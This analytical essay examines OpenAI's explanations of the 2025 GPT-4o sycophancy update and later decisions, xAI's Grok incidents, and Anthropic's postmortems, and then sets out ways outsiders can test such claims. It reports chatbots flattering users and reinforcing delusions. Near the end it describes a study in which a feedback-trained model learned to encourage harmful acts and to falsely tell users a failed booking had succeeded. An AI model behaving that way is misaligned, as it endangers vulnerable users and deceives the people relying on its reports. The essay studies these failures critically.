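OpenAI said the rollback gave ChatGPT's users "an earlier version with more balanced behavior", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries count that version, GG, among the sycophantic ones. Most readers would take OpenAI's wording to mean that it had solved the problem for the time being. Altman posted on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, which implies that the problem began before HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose GG because going back further would have lost its improvements in math, science and coding.

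Sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as a GPT-4o version dated November 20, 2024. The Times's identification of the March update seems more likely, because OpenAI wrote that it had returned to the "previous" version and the March update was more recent than the November one.

The innocent reading of "more balanced" is plausible. GG probably was more balanced than HH, and Altman had publicly criticized the earlier update, so OpenAI wasn't hiding its fault. But neither post repeated his criticism or explained why OpenAI had stopped at GG, so users who relied on the posts would have had little reason to stay cautious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. They don't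 assign each case to a version, but they describe ChatGPT as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout that spring and summer.

If GG was already too flattering, OpenAI's explanation of the cause is incomplete too. A signal introduced in April can't have caused a fault in a model released in March, and the primary signal can't have been restraining sycophancy as well as OpenAI implied. The trouble may be even older than GG, which came out only in late March. That month, Altman and other leaders received a stream of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

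*OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, a Decoder article drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a possible older cause. OpenAI's researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o. People who like flattery will tend to choose it in these comparisons, just as they will tend to give it a thumbs-up. The article doesn't specify which updates used this data, so its role in GG or HH is uncertain. Experts also told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix, so one new signal is unlikely to explain all of it.

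Still, the core of OpenAI's diagnosis has decent support. On the Monday of the rollback, the teams that work on ChatGPT met to examine what had gone into the update, and they blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI published much the same conclusion, with more hedging. The interviews are therefore good evidence that OpenAI believed its explanation, but much weaker evidence that the explanation was correct, because the employees and the postmortem both relied on the same internal inquiry. Outside researchers can test whether training on user approval makes models flatter people, but they would need OpenAI's data to measure how much it contributed to this update's sycophancy.

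### What counted as a positive signal

In its postmortem, OpenAI's only stated reason for releasing HH was "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". Elsewhere, it wrote that the A/B tests seemed to show that these users liked the model. Four employees told the Times that users also came back to HH more often each day.

Whether users return the next day is a different measure from whether they like an answer. Someone can return because the chatbot solved a problem, because it praised them, or because they have become attached to it. The return rate is also more closely tied to OpenAI's commercial interests, since a company that sells subscriptions benefits from a daily habit whatever its cause. Readers who knew about the return rate would have questioned the release more closely.

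OpenAI disclosed that it looks at usage data, listing "usage patterns" in its general description of A/B tests alongside thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences. But it didn't connect usage patterns to this update or say whether usage had risen or fallen. A careful reader could have guessed that usage was among the positive signals but couldn't have confirmed it.

By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the April update, told the Times that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. He said this was controversial at the time because researchers didn't see why usage mattered.

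When the Times asked about this, OpenAI described its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT "useful enough to come back to". This is a reasonable defense of the metric for many products, because people abandon tools that don't help them.

The return rate is less convincing evidence of usefulness for a model that flatters people, because flattery can bring them back without making the model more useful. Research that OpenAI helped conduct also gave some reason for doubt. In late 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. The people who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This shows that more use isn't reliable evidence of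 more benefit, though it doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because people who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more.

The return rate also fits poorly with OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Whether people come back day after day is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and HH apparently did well on both. If so, part of the problem was treating users' reactions as a measure of their interests, over any period. In the short post, OpenAI planned to give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction", which could repeat the mistake if the company measured satisfaction by how often people return.

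### Choosing HH from several versions

OpenAI presented its decision as whether to release or withhold one update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an earlier stage, in which engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training and narrowed them down to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The engineers then A/B tested these on some users, and one version, HH, stood out.

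Users' reactions could have favored flattery twice, first through the reward signals used in training and again when OpenAI compared the finished versions. Even without training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a company that picks the version users like best among similar versions will tend to pick a more flattering one. OpenAI came close to acknowledging this when it wrote that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. But it described this as a failure to catch a bad model, when the tests had also helped to select that model.

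The A/B results also make it hard to apply the but-for test, because HH won on both user ratings and return rate. OpenAI might have released it for its ratings alone, for its return rate alone, or only because it had both, and outsiders can't tell which. If users had preferred one version but returned more often to another, OpenAI's choice between them would have shown which result mattered more to the company.

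Many readers have treated OpenAI's motive as settled. The Times wrote that "performance metrics won out over vibes", a phrase that covers ratings as well as return rates. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the Times article, reported that management had approved the release in order to prioritize engagement metrics. This is a claim about why the managers wanted the release, whereas the Times's phrase describes which evidence prevailed. The claim may be true, but the four employees' report doesn't establish it on its own.

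Lambert, writing two days after the postmortem, argued that the sycophancy was unintended and came from an error in training and evaluation. Many well-regarded people he knew thought instead that OpenAI had intended the change and reversed it only because of the backlash. Lambert argued that researchers habitually trust measurements over gut feeling, and nearly all the measurements of this update looked good. He had also talked to leading people who train model behavior at several laboratories, and he reported that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar".

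Lambert's evidence and the Times's are compatible. Lambert had spoken to people who train models, while the return rate mattered to Turley and the product team, who measured how users responded to the finished versions. A researcher could honestly work on improving answers while the product team's metrics influenced which version reached the public. Lambert's general point about trusting measurements also holds if the return rate was one of them. That point explains why OpenAI overruled its testers, but not why the company chose to measure daily returns.

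### Did anyone flag sycophancy?

The sharpest conflict is over OpenAI's statement in the postmortem that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". OpenAI said it had discussed the risk earlier, and explained that some expert testers had been more concerned about the model's tone and style.

A member of Model Behavior told the Times that the team objected to HH because the model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. This describes sycophancy, whether or not anyone used the word. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

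The sentence could still be accurate in a narrow sense if nobody entered sycophancy as a formal concern in the launch review and the discussion stayed on Slack. It could also mean that OpenAI hadn't told its testers to look for sycophancy, which is how *The User Is Always… a Genius!* interprets "flagged." The timing is uncertain too, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the Slack channel just before they describe the decision to release HH but don't date it. The channel might have covered GPT-4o more generally, in which case its discussions would be among the earlier ones that OpenAI had acknowledged.

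Even on these readings, the postmortem left the wrong impression that the testers had sensed something odd but couldn't identify it. According to the employees, the team with the most expertise in ChatGPT's tone had identified the fault fairly precisely. Overruling a correct diagnosis is harder to excuse than overruling a vague feeling, so the difference affects how much blame OpenAI deserves.

None of this shows that OpenAI's account of the decision was a pretext. The company had positive results from users, which outweighed the testers' doubts, and it disclosed both facts. But it described the results in terms unlikely to suggest a commercial motive, and the doubts in terms unlikely to suggest a clear warning. Whoever wrote the postmortem may have chosen this wording deliberately, or may have seen only a summary that reduced all the A/B results to "users liked it" and everything Model Behavior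 had said to "felt off".

### Later lawsuits and investigations

Several legal proceedings could produce better evidence, but they don't appear to have made records of the April decision public yet. Elon Musk's suit, which claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, went to trial in spring 2026, and lawyers showed the jury internal emails, text messages and diary entries. According to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026), the judge didn't want the trial to become a debate over AI's dangers, and the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

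Other cases address sycophancy directly. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT's sycophancy to draw users into deeper conversations, regardless of truth or safety. The complaint cites press reports, published studies and users' conversations, which can show how ChatGPT behaved but are weak evidence of what OpenAI intended. Eight more states sued on October 14, 2026, also claiming that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging. Nobody has proved these allegations in court (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026).

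The most promising source is the set of records that 42 states subpoenaed from OpenAI in June 2026. According to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, the subpoena covers how the company keeps users engaged and ChatGPT's sycophancy. If the records include the Slack channel, its first messages would show whether Model Behavior had named the problem before April 24. The A/B report given to whoever approved HH would show how prominently it listed the daily return rate, if at all.

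## How do the stated reasons hold up in other cases?

Reporters interviewed dozens of OpenAI employees about the company in the year of the sycophancy update. For most changes, outsiders have much less evidence, perhaps a leaked sales target or an anonymous account of a meeting. In some cases they have only the company's own files.

### OpenAI loosens ChatGPT's restrictions

By autumn 2025 OpenAI had made ChatGPT more cautious with distressed users. GPT-5, the default model since August, pushed back more against delusions. In September the company began testing a system that sent individual messages on emotional topics to a more careful model, as Turley explained in a statement reposted by Willison (2025).

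On October 14 Altman announced on X that OpenAI would make ChatGPT less restrictive. In his post, which Defector reprinted in full, he said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no such problems. He said the company could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had new tools and had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues." A version with more of GPT-4o's personality would follow within weeks, and erotica for verified adults in December.

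Altman also seemed to deny a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes his promise that ChatGPT would act like a friend "only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing". But he denied only that OpenAI would push friendliness on people to increase usage. OpenAI could still have offered the option because people who wanted a friend would use ChatGPT more.

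OpenAI wanted more usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Gizmodo later described the memo and the loosening as happening around the same time.

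The timing doesn't establish that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT to hit the target. Hill and Valentino-DeVries date the Code Orange only to October, so Turley may have sent it after Altman's post. Altman also tied the erotica to age checks that OpenAI was already introducing, so at least part of the plan was older than the announcement. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, says that leaders had declared a "code red", the level above Code Orange, several times before the one in December. If a company often declares emergencies, many of its product changes will fall close to one by chance.

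Even with a firm date for the memo, outsiders would face a harder problem, because the public and private reasons overlap. Altman wrote that the restrictions made ChatGPT less enjoyable, and Turley wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. These are much the same complaint, though Altman's is about the loss to users and Turley's is about the loss to the company. OpenAI may have wanted to loosen ChatGPT's restrictions in order to grow, and may have thought it could because of its safety work. Both reasons would then pass the but-for test. To separate them, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI would have done if the safety results had been bad. Launch criteria that OpenAI wrote down before it had the results could show this.

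An earlier remark by Altman is better evidence of motive than the date. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, recalls an August podcast in which Altman said he was proud that OpenAI resisted things that would "juice growth or revenue", such as a "sex bot avatar". So two months before the announcement, he already saw sexual content as a commercial temptation. But an avatar is a different product from written erotica for verified adults, and when critics attacked the plan, he defended it by saying that adults should be free to use AI as they want. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* (2025) also quotes him saying there was "no plan to change" the strict policies on mental health.

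Outsiders can more easily check whether OpenAI had mitigated the problems. The company published its evidence on October 27, 13 days after Altman's claim. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the relevant update to October 3, so the work preceded his claim. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the update reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%, depending on the topic, compared with the mid-August version of GPT-5.

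In an automated test on difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by almost 90%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on similar conversations found only 39% fewer undesirable responses. The two comparisons use different older models and probably different conversations, so they don't contradict each other, but I wouldn't rely much on the automated score alone.

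 Experts also agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, wrote in a New York Times essay that the company should "show its work" (quoted in Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*). OpenAI had by then disclosed that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In the version of the essay that DT Next published as *Moral hazard*, Adler objects that there were no earlier figures to compare this with. He is right that OpenAI gave no earlier figures for the number of users in distress, but it did publish before-and-after figures for how the model responded to them.

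Some of the best-known outside tests came too early to judge the October update. Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, tested ChatGPT on August 28 and 29 with 79 prompts that showed signs of psychosis and 79 neutral ones. Clinicians rated the answers without knowing which version had produced them. Compared with neutral prompts, the odds of a worse rating for psychotic prompts were about 9 times higher with GPT-5, 14 times higher with GPT-4o and 43 times higher with the free version. One of the researchers, Amandeep Jutla, told The Washington Times (2026) that the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o wasn't statistically meaningful. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found GPT-5 slightly worse, with harmful content in 63 of 120 responses against 52 for GPT-4o. According to Futurism, OpenAI replied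 that this test didn't reflect the October improvements, a fair objection that also applies to Shen's study.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) offers more support for OpenAI. The researchers had another AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations, and research assistants graded each reply. In ChatGPT itself, GPT-4o behaved badly three times as often as GPT-5, adjusted for severity, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn. The researchers also compared their early October results for GPT-5 through the API with another project's results from mid-August. In August, bad behaviors outnumbered good ones by about ten to one, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. This fits a real improvement around the time of the update, but the researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, and OpenAI's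 own GPT-5 did the grading for this comparison.

So "mitigate" is defensible if it means "reduce". But this evidence doesn't support "safely", because all of it concerns the cautious ChatGPT, and Altman was announcing a warmer version that hadn't been released.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its erotica feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said it was refocusing on other products. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment first. That second reason fits poorly with the confidence OpenAI showed in October. By Adler's account, OpenAI banned erotica in 2021 because of users' intense attachments, so the company had known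 about the issue for years.

### OpenAI retires GPT-4o

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that GPT-4o's users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day. It also said that retiring GPT-4o would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. The announcement didn't mention harm.

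OpenAI officials did mention GPT-4o's potential for harm in private, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Mint. People briefed on the decision said officials had told internal meetings that they were scrapping the model in part because this potential was difficult to contain, and that they preferred to move users to safer models. The Decoder's summary made a stronger claim, that the concern "played a central role". The evidence, which comes from anonymous sources, supports only the Journal's "in part".

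The usage figure may well be accurate, but OpenAI helped lower it. By then, only people paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep those people happy. Its employees credited GPT-4o with large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions over its removal. But maintaining fewer models is simpler, as OpenAI more or less said.

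Outside tests suggest that the unpublished safety reason was a good one. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures how readily models endorse delusions, gives GPT-4o a score of 36.7 and the later GPT-5.4 a score of 1.2. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, scored 32.1. In a study described by 404 Media, with conversations of up to 116 turns, GPT-4o was among the riskiest models, and GPT-5.2, which most users had moved to, was safer. However, *Clinical Assessment of Psychological Safety Across GPT Model Generations* found that GPT-5-mini recognized crises better than GPT-4o but gave less safe advice.

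Evidence from actual patients is weaker. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found a high number of cases in one American hospital system's records after GPT-4o's release, but its design can't show that the model caused them. The Human Line Project, a support group, says that most of the 300 cases of delusion it has collected involve GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for a long time, it would probably account for most of these cases even if it were no worse than other models.

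Even if a reason for retiring GPT-4o was good, it may not have been the one OpenAI acted on. OpenAI first tried to retire the model in August 2025 and restored it for subscribers after an outcry. In late October, Altman said publicly that the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but promised to keep it for paying adults, at least for now. The company knew about the harm for months and kept the model anyway. What had changed by January, according to OpenAI, was that the successors were better and few people still used GPT-4o. These published reasons may explain the timing of the retirement, and the harm may explain why OpenAI wanted to retire the model at all.

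Litigation may explain why OpenAI left out a reason that would have reflected well on it. The company was facing 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users' suicides and mental breakdowns, and plaintiffs could have quoted an announcement that called the model hard to make safe. But no published evidence shows that lawyers shaped the text, and Altman had already conceded much of the point in October. OpenAI may also have wanted to spare users' feelings. The Journal's sources say that staff worked on how to announce the retirement in a way that respected users, and people who regarded GPT-4o as a friend might not have wanted to hear that it was dangerous. Outsiders who look only for motives worse than the stated one would have missed the safety motive.

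### xAI explains Grok's outbursts

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It promised to review prompt changes more strictly and to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

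xAI had an obvious interest in describing the change as unauthorized. Musk had himself accused South African politicians of encouraging genocide against white people, so many readers suspected that the instruction reflected his wishes. That suspicion is also only an inference from an incentive. The published prompts can't settle it, because xAI began publishing them after the incident. Even a complete copy of the altered prompt would show what the instruction was and not who had permission to add it. For that, outsiders would need the edit history and the approval rules in force that day.

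The published prompts were more useful in July. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized four days later and blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot and was separate from the underlying language model. It said outdated instructions in this code had made Grok too likely to echo users' posts, including extremist ones, for about 16 hours.

Outsiders could compare this explanation with the GitHub record. Two days before the outburst, xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it removed the line once the scandal broke. So the company was deliberately pushing Grok in a more provocative direction, shortly after Musk announced that he had improved it. The explanation about old code could still be true, since the new line and the old instructions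 may both have contributed. Outsiders can't measure how much each contributed without access to the whole system.

xAI's explanation also reveals a limit of publishing prompts. If it is true, instructions reached Grok by a route that readers of the published file couldn't see. And "faulty code" is a slightly misleading name for the cause, since the outdated code contained sentences that somebody had written to give Grok a certain manner. Running them again may have been an accident, but someone had once chosen them.

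### Anthropic denies a motive

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Some suspected that Anthropic was quietly saving computing power at busy times. In a postmortem that September, Anthropic blamed three infrastructure bugs and said that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load.

One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third disrupted how the system picks each next word. These details count against the suspicion that the company was cutting costs, because stray Thai characters don't reduce computing, and a company trying to save money would have found a less obvious way.

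But the cause Anthropic admitted for the first bug was close to the motive it denied. According to Anthropic, the misrouting at first affected fewer than 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Then a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers raised that to 16% in the worst hour. Managing server load therefore helped to degrade the answers, even if nobody at Anthropic intended that. A user who suspected Anthropic of deliberately giving worse answers to manage load would have been right that the two were connected, though possibly wrong that it was deliberate.

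A postmortem can't prove a developer's claim that it never lowers model quality when demand is high. A single internal message ordering a cheaper setting at peak hours would disprove the claim, but confirming it would require checking everywhere such an order might be. An independent auditor could come reasonably close by comparing server settings at busy and quiet times and reading the capacity plans. Outsiders could also send the same questions at different hours. If quality didn't fall when demand rose, that would support the claim, but only for the models and dates they tested.

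According to Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem on Claude Code, the company had deliberately lowered the default effort, trading some quality for speed. This doesn't contradict the 2025 denial, which ruled out only demand and server load as reasons for reducing quality. But a reader who took the denial to mean that Anthropic would never knowingly trade quality for something else would have been wrong within seven months.

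## What can outsiders test without access to the company?

Anyone with an account can run several tests, such as sending a chatbot the same questions at busy and quiet hours. Outsiders can also ask the same questions before and after an update to check whether the model's behavior changed as the developer described and whether a promised improvement arrived. They can test a claimed cause by recreating it in a model they control. Neither of these last two methods shows why the company made its decision. To learn that, outsiders need situations where the stated reason would lead the company to do one thing and its incentives would lead it to do another.

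### Comparing two versions of a model

In a before-and-after test, researchers send a fixed set of prompts to two dated versions of a model and score the answers, ideally without knowing which version wrote each one. In an early test of this kind, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared a few fixed versions of ChatGPT. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that put the same benchmark questions to ChatGPT every day and every month to catch smaller changes. The paper mentions budgets, engineering constraints and legal pressure as possible reasons for the changes, but expressly leaves aside the question of why they happen.

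The number of prompts matters a good deal. Suppose the old version flatters the user in 10% of its answers and the new one in 15%. With 100 prompts per version, researchers would expect to count about 10 flattering answers and 15, a gap that chance could easily produce. They usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of detecting one that does. A standard approximation for the number of prompts per version is:

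n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of flattery, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 prompts per version, and smaller changes require far more.

| Old rate of flattery | New rate of flattery | Prompts needed per version |
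|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 30% | about 60 |

Sending identical prompts to both versions can bring these numbers down, because researchers can then compare the two answers to each prompt directly.

Most hands-on tests by journalists and users are much too small. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist tried five ways of getting ChatGPT to flatter or agree. ChatGPT resisted three times, gave some ground twice and never became sycophantic by the journalist's standards. But a model that flattered people 30% of the time would pass all five such tests about one time in six. The journalist acknowledged that the experiment was tiny.

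A large number of messages doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the formula assumes the prompts are independent. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes about 391,000 messages from only 19 people. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5, and the researchers still didn't have enough data to say whether the two models differed.

Replies in a long test conversation aren't independent either, since a chatbot that flatters the user in one reply will probably do so in the next. Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 conversations of 20 turns with each model they tested in ChatGPT, or 280 replies per model. If the correlation between replies in the same conversation were 0.2 (an invented figure), those 280 replies would provide only about as much information as 58 independent ones. Kirgis and colleagues calculated their margins of error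 from the differences between conversations rather than treating every reply as new evidence. The threefold difference they found between GPT-4o and GPT-5 was large enough to detect in a small sample, but a rise from 10% to 15% probably would not have been.

### Getting hold of the right version

Researchers also need access to both versions. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, so anyone who didn't save its answers at the time would now need OpenAI to supply the model. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compared the original May 2024 release of GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 Instant. That comparison covers 19 months of changes, so it can't isolate the effect of any one update.

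A model's name doesn't always identify it either. The GPT-5 model whose behavior reversed between August and October 2025 was called "gpt-5-chat-latest" in the API both times. Names like this refer to whatever version is current. A name with a date in it is safer but offers no guarantee. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that other audits have shown that providers may serve quantized versions of a model, which store its numbers less precisely, without telling customers.

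Most researchers test models through the API because they can automate it. Most people use the app, where a hidden system prompt and extra filters may change the answers. When Kirgis and colleagues tested both, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API as in ChatGPT, and in ChatGPT it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way. A researcher who used only the API would therefore have overestimated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

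Researchers can find out how much a published system prompt contributes to a model's behavior by running the same model with and without it. If the prompt isn't published, they have to test the app by hand, as Kirgis's research assistants did when they copied every message into and out of ChatGPT.

Some developers will give outside researchers better access. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI systems, got privileged access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how their apps differ from their APIs. It found that the apps were not generally safer than the APIs, apart from banners that direct people to sources of help. This fits what Kirgis and colleagues found for GPT-5 but not what they found for GPT-4o. Transluce couldn't check GPT-4o in the app because OpenAI had already removed it from ChatGPT.

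Companies grant this kind of access voluntarily and can withdraw it. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, recalls that in 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, and that in 2023 Twitter ended free API access for academics. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, also points out that chatbots are harder to audit than social media, because outsiders can collect public posts but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Transluce published a template of the agreements it had signed with the three developers, so readers can at least judge the conditions of its access.

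### Choosing what to measure

In the study that 404 Media described, Nicholls and colleagues tested how models respond after a long conversation with someone who is losing touch with reality. A researcher played "Lee", an isolated and depressed man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. The team then gave five models either none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by prompts about topics such as stopping psychiatric medication or cutting off family. Raters scored each of the 200 answers from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and safe behavior, without knowing which model had written it.

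| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with all 116 turns, while GPT-5.2's fell slightly, so a test made up of single questions would have understated the difference between them. But the study used only one fictional user, and the researchers collected a single answer for almost every combination of model, prompt and history. They generated five more answers for two of the combinations and got largely consistent results.

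In a larger study, Transluce ran over 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviors. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations held through the API, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models.

With 14 measures, some apparent changes may be due to chance. Someone who compared two identical models on 14 unrelated behaviors, with a 5% risk of a false difference on each, would have about an even chance of finding at least one. The drop in delusion reinforcement that Transluce found is far too large to be explained this way, but smaller changes on a long list of measures deserve more suspicion.

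A developer can also improve on one measure while the underlying problem remains. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that in Transluce's tests, helpful and harmful behavior increasingly occurred in the same answer. A model might tell a suicidal user to seek support and then write the user's farewell note. Anyone who counted only referrals to help would record that answer as a success.

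Averages can hide changes too. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), a Canadian research group, ran multi-turn attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. Its policy memo, *Online Harms AI Audit*, reports that after one update to Gemini, the overall failure rate stayed about the same, but the rate rose for some harms and fell for others. After such an update, a company could truthfully say its chatbot was no less safe overall, even though users exposed to one of the harms that had increased would be worse off.

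Simulated users may also behave unlike real ones. Kirgis and colleagues took their opening prompts from Spiral-Bench, whose simulated user is a trusting "seeker" who is easily influenced, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. *DelusionEval* avoids this problem by replaying 589 conversation histories from 18 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. But those people were responding to another model and might have said something else to the one being tested. Stanford's page on the project reports that some delusion-linked behaviors have become less common in larger and newer models, but that rates remain high and newer models aren't better on every measure.

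Together, these tests give decent support to OpenAI's claim of progress. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. The threefold difference that Kirgis and colleagues measured is a reduction of about two-thirds, although it also counts harmful advice and other bad behavior. The independent studies use different prompts, graders and versions of GPT-4o, and all of them found its successors safer overall. They can't confirm OpenAI's exact figure or show which change in training produced the improvement.

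### Checking a model against its published rules

If a developer has published rules for its models, outsiders can test whether the models follow them, even without an earlier version for comparison. Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy in April 2025. The GPT-4o update therefore broke a published rule, whatever caused the fault.

Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 20 prompts for each of the 118 statements in the documents and had AI models judge whether the answers complied. In their main test, they used each developer's own model as the judge, reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules as that developer's own model interprets them. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

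The researchers deliberately selected prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers, so these results don't estimate how often the models break the rules in ordinary use. The judges also made mistakes. One of OpenAI's rules asked models to respond to emergencies with a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save someone's life. A low score can therefore mean that a rule is badly written.

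Twenty prompts per rule are enough to find blatant violations but too few to detect small changes. By the formula above, a test of that size could reliably detect a rise in violations from 10% only if the new rate were close to 50%. To learn whether a developer kept a particular promise, researchers would do better to write several hundred prompts about that one rule. They should also test the model against the text in force when the developer released it, since a developer can improve its compliance by rewriting the rule.

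### Reproducing a claimed cause

Outsiders can train their own model on users' approval to check whether a thumbs-up signal tends to make a model sycophantic, as OpenAI said happened with GPT-4o.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported such a test five months before the GPT-4o update. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights anyone can download. The model answered simulated users, and another AI model rated each answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down as the user would. Training then made the approved kinds of answer more likely. The researchers repeated this cycle until approval stopped rising.

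The model behaved almost entirely well at the start, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It learned to encourage users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and to agree strongly with any political opinion. In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave the model bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

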